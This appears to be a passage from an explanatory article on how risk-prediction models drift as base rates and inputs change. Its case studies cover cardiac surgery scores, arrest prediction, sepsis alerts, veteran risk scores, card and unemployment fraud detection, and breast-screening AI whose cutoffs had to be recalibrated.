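The risk factors also did not all become less dangerous at the same rate. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let the model's weights change over time. Emergency operations stayed about as risky relative to other operations, while poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta carried less risk than the original model assumed. Changing only the intercept would therefore have corrected the average predicted risk but left the predictions wrong for some groups of patients.

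Hospitals and regulators also use such models to judge surgeons by comparing actual deaths with predicted ones. Once the national ratio had fallen to 0.37, a hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate for their level of risk would still have had a ratio of 0.74, which looks better than expected. Jenkins and colleagues point out that constant updating is awkward here because a fair comparison between hospitals needs a common standard. They also note that a new model can be out of date from the start. A model fitted to five years of data in which an outcome is steadily becoming more common will be calibrated to the middle of that period.

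The developers of the EuroSCORE published a successor, EuroSCORE II, in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) examined its performance every three months on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, so EuroSCORE II also overpredicted deaths.

At other hospitals, a score can instead predict too few deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* covers 1,486 operations at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of the patients would die, and 7.9% did. The additive EuroSCORE, an older version, came closer, with 1.5 actual deaths for each predicted death, compared with 2.5 for EuroSCORE II. The older version overpredicts deaths in modern surgery, which happened to bring it closer to this hospital's high mortality. According to *Risk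 Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, EuroSCORE II is still among the most widely used tools of its kind, and researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3.

### Arrest predictions for a later generation

Crime rates also change over decades, and courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) warned that a model trained on one generation might be badly calibrated for the next. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, using people born between 1979 and 1988, then applied the models to people born in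 the mid-1990s, who reached those ages after a long fall in arrests.

A simple model with a handful of well-known risk factors overpredicted arrests in the younger group by 89%, and a model with up to 35 factors did so by 56%. The AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the simple model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the larger one. Both models overpredicted for Black, Latino and white participants.

The tools courts use rely heavily on criminal history, which these models left out. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at age 17 or 18 to the models and predicted arrests from ages 19 to 24, the simple model still overpredicted by about 67% and the larger one by about 35%.

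A lower base rate was only part of the cause. When Montana and colleagues refitted the simple model to the younger group, the intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, which lowers the predicted odds of arrest by about 60% for a person at the model's reference values. Having a single parent or caregiver also became a much stronger predictor, and having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from lowering the predicted risk to raising it.

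A programme that always served the riskiest quarter of young people, whatever their absolute risk, would avoid the problem of inflated scores, but it might serve the wrong people. When the old models picked the riskiest quarter of the younger group, models trained on that group agreed with only 53% of those picks on average. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the small samples. Montana and colleagues found more overlap, 65% to 98%, when they compared different methods within the older group. But those methods all learned from the same people, so the comparison doesn't show how much two models would disagree if they had learned from separate samples of one generation.

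Earlier work on the same participants attributed the fall in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing. Many of the downward trends have since stopped or reversed, so a correction that assumed they would continue could also have been wrong. The participants were a sample of the general population, and people already facing charges may differ from them.

### Bail reform

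Legislators sometimes change a base rate on purpose. Koepke and Robinson (2018) argued that bail reform leaves courts with risk tools that predict from a past base rate. The tools rely on records of defendants under the old rules, and defendants are less likely to miss a hearing after a successful reform.

Suppose a court detains anyone whose predicted risk of missing a hearing is at least 30%. It then starts sending reminders, which halve every defendant's odds of missing one. A defendant who scores 30% now has a real risk of about 18%, but the court still detains him because the tool doesn't account for the reminders. His case can't be used to correct the tool either, because no one can observe whether he would have come to court if released.

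Many tools only sort defendants into higher and lower risk groups, and one possible defence is that this order may stay the same after a reform. Montana and colleagues answer that how serious a mistake is depends on the absolute risk, and the riskiest tenth of defendants may not be very risky after a successful reform. The researchers are more sympathetic to the defence that judges would otherwise decide unaided, and that a judge's sense of who is dangerous may also come from an earlier period. They recommend updating the tools more often instead of abandoning them. New York City used its 2003 tool for predicting missed hearings without an update until 2020.

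### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 changed hospitals within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model gives patients a score from 0 to 100, meant as their percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Karandeep Singh, who led the University of Michigan's clinical AI committee, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the university's hospital system, Michigan Medicine, used a cutoff of 6 for its inpatients and that many other institutions used 5 or 6.

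Wong and colleagues applied a fixed cutoff of 6 at 24 hospitals in four US health systems and aligned the results by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
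| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The proportion of patients with an alert more than doubled. The larger hospitals generally followed this pattern, while the smaller ones varied more.

Cancelled operations can explain much of the change in the proportion. Hospitals had sent home or turned away many of their healthier patients, so those who remained were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among only 6,634 people would have raised the proportion from 9% to about 14% without any change in the model or in anyone's health.

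Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their study can't explain the other 410 alerts a day. The same rise in alerts could have come from more patients developing sepsis, in which case the PPV probably rose, as it did in the imaginary service's outbreak. It could also have come from COVID-19 making patients without sepsis look as though they had it, in which case the PPV may have fallen.

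Even a correct alert might have been of little use. Hospitals designed many of their sepsis responses for bacterial infections, and Wong and colleagues note that these responses may not suit patients with COVID-19. A correct alert can also be disruptive when nurses are already overworked.

Singh told Piatek that the nurses whose complaints led Michigan to pause its alerts in April 2020 had reported a rise "at levels that felt untenable". Counting alerts might have revealed the problem later than tracking the share of patients who triggered them. One week after the first case, the 24 hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than usual, although that share was growing.

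The nurses' reports were good evidence about workload but not about accuracy. The published figures don't show whether the PPV rose or fell during this period. Michigan may therefore have switched off its alerts when they were most often right, if the PPV had risen, or removed a growing number of false alarms, if it had fallen.

### A national score that always flags one veteran in ten

Kolla and colleagues' study of the Care Assessment Needs score does include outcomes. The US Veterans Health Administration calculates this score every week for more than five million veterans to predict who will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top 10% as high risk. Kolla and colleagues took scores from each December between 2016 and 2020 and checked what had happened by the following March. The version they studied came into use only in January 2019, so they calculated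 the earlier scores retrospectively, using the same weights throughout.

Because the flag rate is fixed at about 10%, the formula from earlier shows how much of the fall in PPV, from 18.3% to 14.3%, the base rate can explain:

PPV = base rate × sensitivity / flag rate

In December 2016, sensitivity was 48.4%. With the same sensitivity and the 2020 base rate, the PPV would be 0.0297 × 0.484 / 0.0999, or 14.4%. The lower base rate therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall. The table repeats the calculation for each year, using the published shares of true and false flags. (Its PPVs differ by up to 0.1 points from those that Kolla and colleagues report, probably because of rounding and resampling.)

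| Scores from December | Base rate | Sensitivity | Actual PPV | PPV if only the base rate had changed since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 47.8% | 14.2% | 14.4% |

The last two columns stay close together over the whole period, although sensitivity changed somewhat. In the final year the PPV fell by 1.5 points. The base rate accounts for only about 0.8 of those points, and the rest came from a drop in sensitivity from 50.2% to 47.8%. Many inputs also changed that year, as veterans had fewer office visits and more telehealth appointments. A score that relies on past visits and test results may well have become worse at ranking people, though Kolla and colleagues' confidence interval for the drop in sensitivity includes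 zero.

The timing is also odd for a pandemic effect. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the scores from 2016 to 2018, and they link the later drift to COVID-19. But the largest fall in the base rate, from 3.89% to 3.13%, appears in the scores from December 2019. The 90 days after those scores ended in March 2020 and were mostly before the first American lockdowns. Only the study's comparison over all four years includes this fall, because one of the two shorter comparisons ends with the 2018 scores and the other begins with the 2019 scores. Kolla and colleagues list better data and new diagnostic criteria among the general reasons an outcome rate can change, and either might have contributed here.

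Drift over the whole period produced an estimated 18,288 more false positives. A rule that always flags 10% of people makes most of this increase unavoidable, because false positives fill more of the 10% when there are fewer true cases to find.

Better inputs or recalibration would not have solved this. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, and the drift was just as large. We would expect this if the base rate was mainly responsible, since removing inputs doesn't change how many veterans die or go to hospital. Recalibration would normally have left the same people in the top 10%. To get the PPV back to 18%, the agency would have had to flag fewer people. If the scores followed bell curves like those of the imaginary service, it would have flagged about 6.4% of veterans instead of 10%, and caught about 39% of the deaths and hospital stays instead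 of 48%.

One of the agency's quality measures, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, would have given little warning, because it was 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores. Meanwhile, among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the proportion who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Palliative care may still have helped the 2020 group, but it was a different mix of patients from the 2018 group.

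### Models that missed more patients or raised more alarms

At a fixed cutoff, a fall in sensitivity suggests that something besides prevalence has changed. In *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will die within 180 days. Doctors use it to find patients who may benefit from an early conversation about their future care. The model's sensitivity was lower in the later part of 2020 than before the pandemic.

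Parikh and colleagues were concerned about sudden changes in how people used healthcare, and they compared the number of laboratory tests with the number expected. Missing tests are a plausible cause of missed patients, because the model may not detect that someone is getting worse if she has stopped coming in for blood tests. Staff who follow the model would then arrange fewer conversations and might not suspect that anything was wrong.

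*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes models that predict death after surgery at one centre, where about 1% of patients died. In the first wave, the AUC of some models hardly changed, but the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity became much worse. That wave included few patients, so a small number of deaths could have had a large effect on these results.

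Hospitals can also see more alerts without a pandemic or a rise in disease. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They chose the cutoffs on older data and ran the models on records from later years. Hospital M is a community hospital, and hospital H specializes in heart disease and diabetes. The table shows the results for sepsis.

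| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| M: patients flagged | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| H: patients with sepsis | not tested | 3.70% | 3.86% | 3.89% |
| H: patients flagged | not tested | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

At hospital M, sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged almost 50% more patients, an increase the base rate can't explain. The highest possible PPV (the base rate divided by the flag rate) fell from 14.1% in 2018 to 9.7% in 2021. The rise in flags began before COVID-19. Alerts for delirium and kidney injury also increased at hospital M.

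Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the likely reason is that patients' records had become longer, which gave the models more observations to use. This may be right for hospital M, but records at hospital H also grew longer, and alert rates there stayed flat.

The AUC didn't change significantly at either hospital, and neither did the models' clinical usefulness, which the researchers measured by weighing correct flags against false ones. But before comparing the years, they adjusted the data so that the disease was equally common in all of them, which removes any effect of a prevalence shift from the comparison.

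Their method also gives false alarms very little weight at low cutoffs. The sepsis cutoff at hospital M was a risk of 2.67%, which implies that missing a case is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients would do about as much harm as one or two missed cases, even if all of them were false. Nurses might have given false alarms more weight, but none had to answer these alerts because the study was a simulation on stored records. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a company that develops such models.

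### Telling a prevalence shift from a change in risk

Before-and-after records can rule out a pure prevalence shift more easily than they can confirm one. The rising EuroSCOREs and the extra alerts at hospital M are both incompatible with such a shift. The veterans' scores are the best candidate for one among these studies, since the change in base rate explains almost all of the fall in PPV between 2016 and 2020, but the same figures also fit a different explanation.

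If this was a pure prevalence shift, fewer veterans were seriously ill. It may instead have been a concept shift, in which veterans were just as ill but each was about a fifth less likely to die or go into hospital, perhaps because doctors treated more of them at home or because veterans avoided hospitals during the pandemic.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a pure prevalence shift would have produced a PPV of about 14.6% in the 2020 scores, and a uniform fall in risk would have produced 14.4%. Both values fall within the confidence interval for the actual PPV, 13.6% to 15.0%. The predicted sensitivities, 49.2% and 48.4%, also fall within the confidence interval for the actual sensitivity.

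The difference would matter to anyone trying to correct the score without waiting for outcomes, because methods that estimate the base rate from the scores can detect only the first kind of change.

The raw risk scores, before conversion to percentiles, could help separate the two accounts. An analyst could take the score that marked the top 10% in December 2016 and count the veterans who exceeded it in December 2020. A pure prevalence shift would have reduced their share to about 9.7%, while a uniform fall in risk would have left it at 10%. Among 5.5 million veterans, the difference is about 17,000 people, far more than chance would produce. But a modest change in age, in how often veterans had blood tests, or in how clinics recorded visits could easily move as many people across the threshold.

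## Fraud detection during COVID-19

The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed the behaviour of honest customers and fraudsters at the same time. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* describes how American Express customers searched for supplies in supermarkets they had never used, bought everything from pyjamas to prescriptions online, and spent large sums all at once. A typical card-fraud model checks whether the customer has used the shop in the last six months and whether the amount is unusually high, so many honest payments began to look fraudulent.

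According to Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, banks also reported a sharp increase in fraud while their detection systems were producing more false positives. The base rate could also have risen without any extra fraud. If honest customers halve their payments and fraudsters make as many as before, the imaginary service's 200 true cases are among 5,100 payments instead of 10,000, and the base rate rises from 2% to 3.9%.

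A rise in the base rate and a rise in honest payments' scores can partly offset each other's effects on the share of flags that are correct (the PPV). Suppose the base rate rises to 6%, as in the outbreak, and the score of every honest payment rises by half a point. At the old cutoff, weekly flags go from 650 to about 1,670 and missed frauds from 40 to 120. But the PPV only goes from 24.6% to 28.8%, because the additional frauds offset the additional false alarms. A manager who checked only the PPV would think the system was working slightly better than before.

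### What banks and a vendor reported

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks about their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign. The survey was voluntary, but these banks held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them (about 35%) said the pandemic had harmed their models' performance.

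The survey is good evidence that the problem was common, but it isn't specific to fraud. Banks answered for all their machine-learning applications together and could describe the effect only as large or small, positive or negative. Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were economic changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments), which would affect credit models more than fraud models.

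They say that these changes required banks to recalibrate their models, but the questionnaire didn't cover what banks had done, so it can't show how many of the nine recalibrated, moved a cutoff or waited. A follow-up article, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), called for more continuous monitoring.

American Express gave Tech Brew a more detailed account. When a payment scores above the cutoff, the company declines the card and texts the customer. In February 2020 it was preparing to replace its fraud model with one called Gen X and expected to finish by March. Before Gen X went live, the lockdowns made many of its assumptions wrong, and the company decided to overhaul it.

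In the meantime, staff manually overrode the old model for types of transaction that it would probably have treated as suspicious. This is similar to retuning the cutoff only for those transactions. But it also benefits fraudsters who make the same types of transaction. Tech Brew doesn't report which transactions the company exempted, who approved the exemptions or when they ended.

The overhaul took nearly a year instead of about three months because so many other companies suddenly needed cloud computing. Testing a single idea could take up to a month, and a stage that normally lasts a few weeks ran from about March to September. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021.

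The team also wanted to analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts faster, which would shorten the wait for outcomes on flagged payments. During the launch, managers expected the staff who answer customers' calls to tell them about any mistakes, and they heard of no serious problems. This is some evidence that false alarms were not a serious problem, since people whose cards don't work tend to complain quickly. It is weaker evidence about missed fraud, which a customer may not notice until the next statement.

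Nuno Sebastião, chief executive of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, gave a different account. Almost four months into the crisis, he wrote that clients using machine learning "haven't had to change thresholds". He added that their alert rates had stayed flat and that fraud detection was unchanged, while other organizations might have had to let more payments through without review. He was describing his own company's customers and gave no data to support these claims.

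The claim could still be true of some clients. Feedzai's Andy Renshaw, in *Using Robust Machine Learning Models to Counter Fraud in a Pandemic*, recommends comparing a card's recent spending with its own average over six or eight weeks. About two months into a lockdown, that average would include only lockdown spending, and scores might return to normal without anyone changing the cutoff. But Renshaw concedes that the sudden fall in transactions at the start of the pandemic may have disrupted some models.

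Nor would flat alert rates show that the models were performing as well as before, as the imaginary service's quiet period illustrates.

This evidence is much weaker than the hospital evidence. Wong and colleagues knew the cutoff behind the alerts they counted, and Kolla and colleagues had data on outcomes. But neither American Express nor Feedzai published a cutoff, a PPV or the number of missed frauds, and the Bank of England didn't ask for any of these figures. Banks treat them as commercially confidential, and publishing them could help fraudsters. Even the banks don't know how the payments they declined would have turned out. The evidence is also weaker because the people describing these systems had built them or were selling them.

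### A fraud model tested on payments from 2020

*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the missing measurements. The researchers used online card payments from a major French bank and analysed two countries separately. For each country, they trained models on three quarters of the 2018 payments, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the 2020 payments.

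One model was LightGBM, a common method that combines many decision trees. In one of the two countries, its AUC fell from 0.90 in 2018 to about 0.66 in 2020, and its F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, fell from 21.5% to 0.7%.

Thimonier and colleagues set each cutoff so that the number of flags equalled the number of actual frauds, which makes PPV, sensitivity and F1 equal. The F1 score is therefore also the share of frauds the model caught, which was about 215 of every 1,000 in 2018 and seven of every 1,000 in 2020.

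A bank couldn't set its cutoff this way, because it doesn't know the number of frauds in advance. But this method had already adjusted the cutoff for any change in the base rate, and the model still failed. A change in the base rate alone also wouldn't have lowered the AUC. A new cutoff could not have restored the model's old performance, so the model needed retraining or replacing.

The pandemic may not explain the whole decline. The 2018 and 2020 payments came from two independent datasets that the researchers merged, so differences in how the bank prepared them may have contributed. The model was also about two years old by 2020, whereas American Express updates its model at least once a year. Thimonier and colleagues could not disclose what share of payments were fraudulent, so readers can't work out how much the base rate changed or how many honest customers a given cutoff would have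 affected.

They also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only from honest payments and flag whatever looks different. In theory, these should cope well with new kinds of fraud if honest customers keep behaving as before, but the lockdowns changed how honest customers behaved. The shift affected the anomaly detectors less than LightGBM, but LightGBM detected fraud better overall.

A bank might not have noticed such a decline until it had lost money. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that researchers in this field mostly diagnose drift only after a system's error rate has risen.

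### California's suspended unemployment claims

The best official figures come from California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. About 40,000 workers normally apply each week, but an average of 500,000 a week applied during the first two months of the pandemic. *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a review by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, describes what happened next.

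Much of the fraud targeted a new federal benefit for self-employed people, whose claims the department couldn't check against employers' payroll records. Applicants could also backdate their claims, so a first payment could be worth several thousand dollars. Fraudulent claims fell sharply after the department stopped backdating claims automatically in September 2020.

The department's older identity checks were little help. They sent about 40% of applications to staff for manual review, which came to 24,000 claims a day from May to July 2020. At the start of the pandemic, staff could process about 2,000 a day. A task force appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review, a PPV of 0.2%.

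According to CalMatters (2023), a news organization that investigated the department, the checks caught so few frauds because skilled fraudsters submitted stolen data that matched official records exactly, while real applicants made typing errors or used nicknames. For this type of fraud, a mismatch was if anything a sign of honesty, so no cutoff on the number of mismatches could have made the check useful.

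In December 2020 the department hired Thomson Reuters, whose Pondera software gave fraud scores to nearly 10 million existing claims. The department had tried Pondera in 2014 and 2015 but dropped it in 2016, and later told CalMatters that its costs had outweighed its benefits. That decision may have been reasonable when fraud was rarer. An investigator who had worked with up to 300 of Pondera's alerts a day said the department also needed more people to follow them up.

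Using the new scores, the department suspended payments on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants. At least 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. (An earlier review, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), gives the number of suspended claims as 1.4 million. In a reply published by the California State Auditor, the department counted more than 1.2 million claimants who had to verify their identity and over 150,000 with other eligibility questions, which may explain much of the difference.)

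At most 45% of the 1.1 million flags were therefore correct, and the real PPV may have been far lower. The Pacific Coast Business Times published an early count of how claimants had responded:

| Outcome by early 2021 | People or claims |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
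| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

If only the last group was fraudulent, the PPV was below 7%. The actual PPV depends mostly on how many of the people who never opened the email were fraudsters. Many may have been, but others may have missed the message or already used up their benefits.

The department estimated that fraud had cost the regular state programme $1.3 billion, but it treated a lack of response as evidence of fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the estimate was probably much too high, and calculated from the task force's findings that the true figure could be about $100 million.

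A more flattering figure from 2022 has the same problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California says most halted disability claims are fraudulent* (2022), the department halted 345,000 disability claims linked to 27,000 suspicious doctors. Only 485 of the doctors had verified their identity when the department announced that about 98% of the claims were probably fraudulent. The department may have been right, since a real doctor has good reason to reply. But the estimate depends on counting every doctor who hadn't yet verified as a fraud, and on assuming that the verified doctors had about as many claims each as the others.

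The department hasn't published the cutoff it used for unemployment claims. Its current director, Nancy Farias, told CalMatters that it had followed other states' advice and set its fraud filters "on the high end" of what the technology could do. Because of false flags, more than 600,000 legitimate claimants had to unfreeze their accounts after weeks of missed payments, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022).

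In January 2021 the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that lawmakers ask who had decided to suspend the claims, what criteria they had used and what share they expected to be fraudulent. To the analysts' knowledge, nobody had consulted the legislature. As an alternative, the office proposed notifying flagged claimants and giving them three weeks to verify their identity before stopping their payments. This would have made each false flag much less harmful without changing the cutoff, though some fraudsters would have received three more weeks of benefits.

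The department already had a warning about the harm from false flags. In September 2020 it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards, and the California State Auditor found that the department had no plan to ensure it could unfreeze the legitimate ones.

In January 2022, the California Employment Development Department and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the fraud detection software's rules so that alerts would affect fewer legitimate customers. The department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* describes a plan to compare the software's flags with the department's final decisions in a confusion matrix, but doesn't include the matrix. State law allows the department to withhold details of its fraud controls.

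A month after the recalibration, the Legislative Analyst's Office recommended that the department stop using this software for routine screening, partly because most of the fraud had been in federal programmes that no longer existed. In effect, the base rate that had justified the tool no longer applied, but the department kept using it.

The California Employment Development Department publishes estimates of how many fraudulent claims the software prevented. It estimated 247,220 in 2021 and 50,725 in 2022, and its *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) gives 21,837 for the first eleven months of 2023. The drop of almost 80% between 2021 and 2022 followed both the end of the federal benefits in September 2021 and the new rules in January 2022. Without the confusion matrix, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop, or whether the new rules spared many honest claimants.

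## Two breast-screening systems whose cutoffs had to be reset

Unlike the fraud cases, breast screening has published cutoffs, recorded outcomes, and human readers who judge the same cases as the software. In the UK, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged about 50 to 70 for breast X-rays every three years. Two readers examine each woman's images and can recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, in a step called arbitration. When software acts as a reader, its flag rate is called its recall rate.

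Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Other women have an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screen.

### Aberdeen

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local NHS board ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 stored screens dated April 2016 to March 2019. The vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, supplied a preset cutoff of 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the preset cutoff it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. It caught 97% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 1.6% of its flags were correct.

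The AUC did not show this, a limitation that Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

All five X-ray machines in Aberdeen were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on images from an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on this one. The researchers gave Kheiron a calibration set of 16,204 screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and Kheiron calculated a local cutoff of 0.2938.

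With the new cutoff in place, the researchers noticed another problem. Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. Mia hadn't changed, but the data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update to the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
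| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Women with a cancer found by screening | 0.84% | 0.64% |

The first human reader is a control, because that reader judged images of the same women from the same machines. If the women had become sicker, or their images harder to judge, the human recall rate should have risen too. It varied a little more from month to month after the update but fell slightly, from 5.5% to 4.9%. The staggered update dates are also good evidence against a change in the local population, which is unlikely to have reached each machine on the day of its update.

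A change in prevalence could not have caused the jump, because cancer is so rare in screening that even tripling the number of cases would have raised the recall rate by less than two percentage points. As with the imaginary service's new machine, an automatic correction would have wrongly counted the extra flags as more disease and lowered the cutoff.

The vendor calculated two new cutoffs, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. Few women with cancer had attended since the update, so the researchers supplied 35 more positive screens to make the second cutoff less sensitive to chance.

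They then tested both cutoffs on 45,444 screens that had played no part in the calibration:

| | Recall rate | Cancers flagged (of 303) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset cutoff | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Two local cutoffs | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

The reset would have avoided about 16,000 false recalls and missed 21 more cancers, or roughly 760 fewer false recalls for each additional cancer missed. Most programmes would probably accept that trade. Even so, the 13.0% recall rate is well above the UK's limit of 9%, which applies to the final decision after two readers and arbitration. The total number of additional missed cancers is also unknown, because the researchers counted how many of the 138 interval cancers Mia flagged at the new cutoffs (47) but not how many it would have flagged at the preset one.

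The university's data scientists held the outcomes in a secure environment that the vendor couldn't enter. The vendor ran the model and calculated the cutoffs, using outcomes only for the calibration set. The data scientists measured the results on the remaining data. The researchers considered letting screening centres set their own cutoffs, but thought many would lack the data or expertise to do it well.

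### The same cutoffs four years later

In 2023 the Aberdeen service began using a newer version of Mia on current patients. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that the vendor recommended recalibrating the tool first. Time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used cutoffs from the earlier data, although the X-ray machines now ran software version 1.10.

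Mia flagged 14.6% of the 10,889 women, up from 13.0% in the earlier test, while the human recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the newer machine software may explain Mia's increase. The increase is too large to be sampling error in a group this size, but Mia's monthly recall rate had varied by about five points even under a single software version, so variation between periods is still plausible.

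The team also paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study, which kept the cutoffs from going out of date, but a hospital can't postpone software updates forever.

The design limited the harm that a poor cutoff could do. Readers saw Mia's result only if they had decided not to recall a woman it had flagged. Senior readers then looked at her images again. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 additional cancers, so the flags had some value at the old cutoffs. The number of cancers that both Mia and the readers missed was still unknown, because three-year follow-up was not yet available.

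### London

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a reset made without outcome data. They ran a silent trial of a Google system at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The system scored 9,266 women's images but did not influence their care.

The team had chosen a separate cutoff for each service using images from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recalling two to three times as many women as the first human reader. Cancer outcomes weren't yet available, so the team reset the cutoffs based on recall. They aimed to keep the system's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone.

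| | Service 1, before | Service 1, after | Service 2, before | Service 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's recall rate | 11.3% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Highest recall rate under the rule | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

Service 2 clearly missed the target, with a gap of 5.3 points instead of two. Service 1 met it exactly, but only because its first reader recalled more women in the second period. The system's rate of 6.7% would have been too high compared with the first reader's earlier rate. With 1,862 women in the second period, chance alone could easily move the system's rate by a point in either direction.

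The miss at service 2 isn't very surprising, because the team had about two weeks of data and the mix of women varied substantially from week to week. The readers at service 2 had also become more specific since 2016, so a rule tied to their recall rate was stricter than it would have been in the original data.

The researchers, who included Google staff and NHS partners, calculated the new cutoffs from recall rates because nobody had useful outcome data yet. A three-month follow-up later identified 73 cancers across the trial. The system's AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data, which suggests that the main problem was the cutoff and not the ranking. But the trial was too small to measure how many cancers the reset caused the system to miss, since fewer than 30 of the 73 were in women screened before the reset.

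### Different machines, different cutoffs

Both cases involved the same mammography machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Before the silent trial, Kelly and colleagues tested the Google system on stored images from five UK services. It recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those whose images came from the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen. Only 4,692 women had images from the newer model, compared with 77,840 from the older one, so the newer model's higher recall rate had little effect on the overall rate.

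By 2023 the newer model of machine had become more common, and Kelly and colleagues list this among the likely causes of the London drift, along with changes in the readers and the mix of cases. Two systems from different companies therefore flagged too many cases on the same model of machine. This makes a fault specific to one vendor less likely, though the London data can't separate the machine's effect from that of the other changes.

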